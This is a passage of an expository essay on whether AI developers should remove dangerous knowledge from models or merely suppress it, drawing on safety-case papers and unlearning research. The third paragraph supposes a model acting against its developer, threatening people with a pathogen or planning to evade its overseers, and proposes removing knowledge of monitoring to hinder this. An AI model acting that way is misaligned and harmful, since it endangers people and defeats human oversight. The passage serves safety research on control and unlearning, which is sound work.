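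Roger doubts that developers can rely so heavily on supervision. In a comment on the essay, he points out that a company can almost never tell whether an account belongs to a student or a professional hacker, and that employees may misuse a model too. Someone could also steal the weights, or the company might later release them. Suppression that was adequate for the closed model would then provide very little protection.

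Others want the knowledge gone because of the safety argument they hope to make. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe from arguments that other measures would control it or that it can be trusted. If a model has the knowledge but withholds it, a developer can't claim that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe because it lacks that knowledge, and has to show that the controls work.

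The distinction matters most if the model itself might act against its developer. Closed weights keep outsiders from getting the knowledge, but they don't keep the model from using it. Roger's essay suggests removing knowledge of virology, of the company's staff and situation, and of how people monitor the model. Without this knowledge, a model would find it harder to threaten people with a pathogen or plan ways to evade its overseers. A model that only withholds the knowledge from users might still use it. Roger expects removal to help for a limited period, and not with radically superintelligent systems.

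A. Feder Cooper and colleagues make a different objection in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), arguing that removing information from a model can't by itself achieve many of the legal and policy aims people have for removal. A company might remove every picture of a copyrighted character from the training data, and the model could still draw something very similar from a description. Someone's personal details might also reappear because a user put them in the prompt. *Position* replies to this kind of concern that a retrained model is allowed to answer from other, authorised sources. If the law requires that the model never produce a particular answer, the developer needs a rule about outputs, whatever the weights contain.

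Some of this disagreement is about goals. A law may require a company to delete particular data or to prevent particular outputs, and these call for different evidence. The rest is about facts, since suppression looks better if the weights are likely to stay secret and monitoring catches most misuse, while removal becomes more valuable if someone is likely to steal or release the weights, or if the model might use hidden knowledge for its own ends.

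Removing knowledge from a model is less useful if the model can easily regain it. Developers can measure this directly by giving a filtered model a search tool and a realistic task, then seeing how much of its disadvantage against an unfiltered model remains. In *Deep Ignorance*, putting the right abstract in the prompt removed most of that disadvantage on simple questions. If search did the same on long tasks, developers could not argue that a model with access to the tool is safe because it is incapable of causing harm, even if nothing about the subject remained in its weights.
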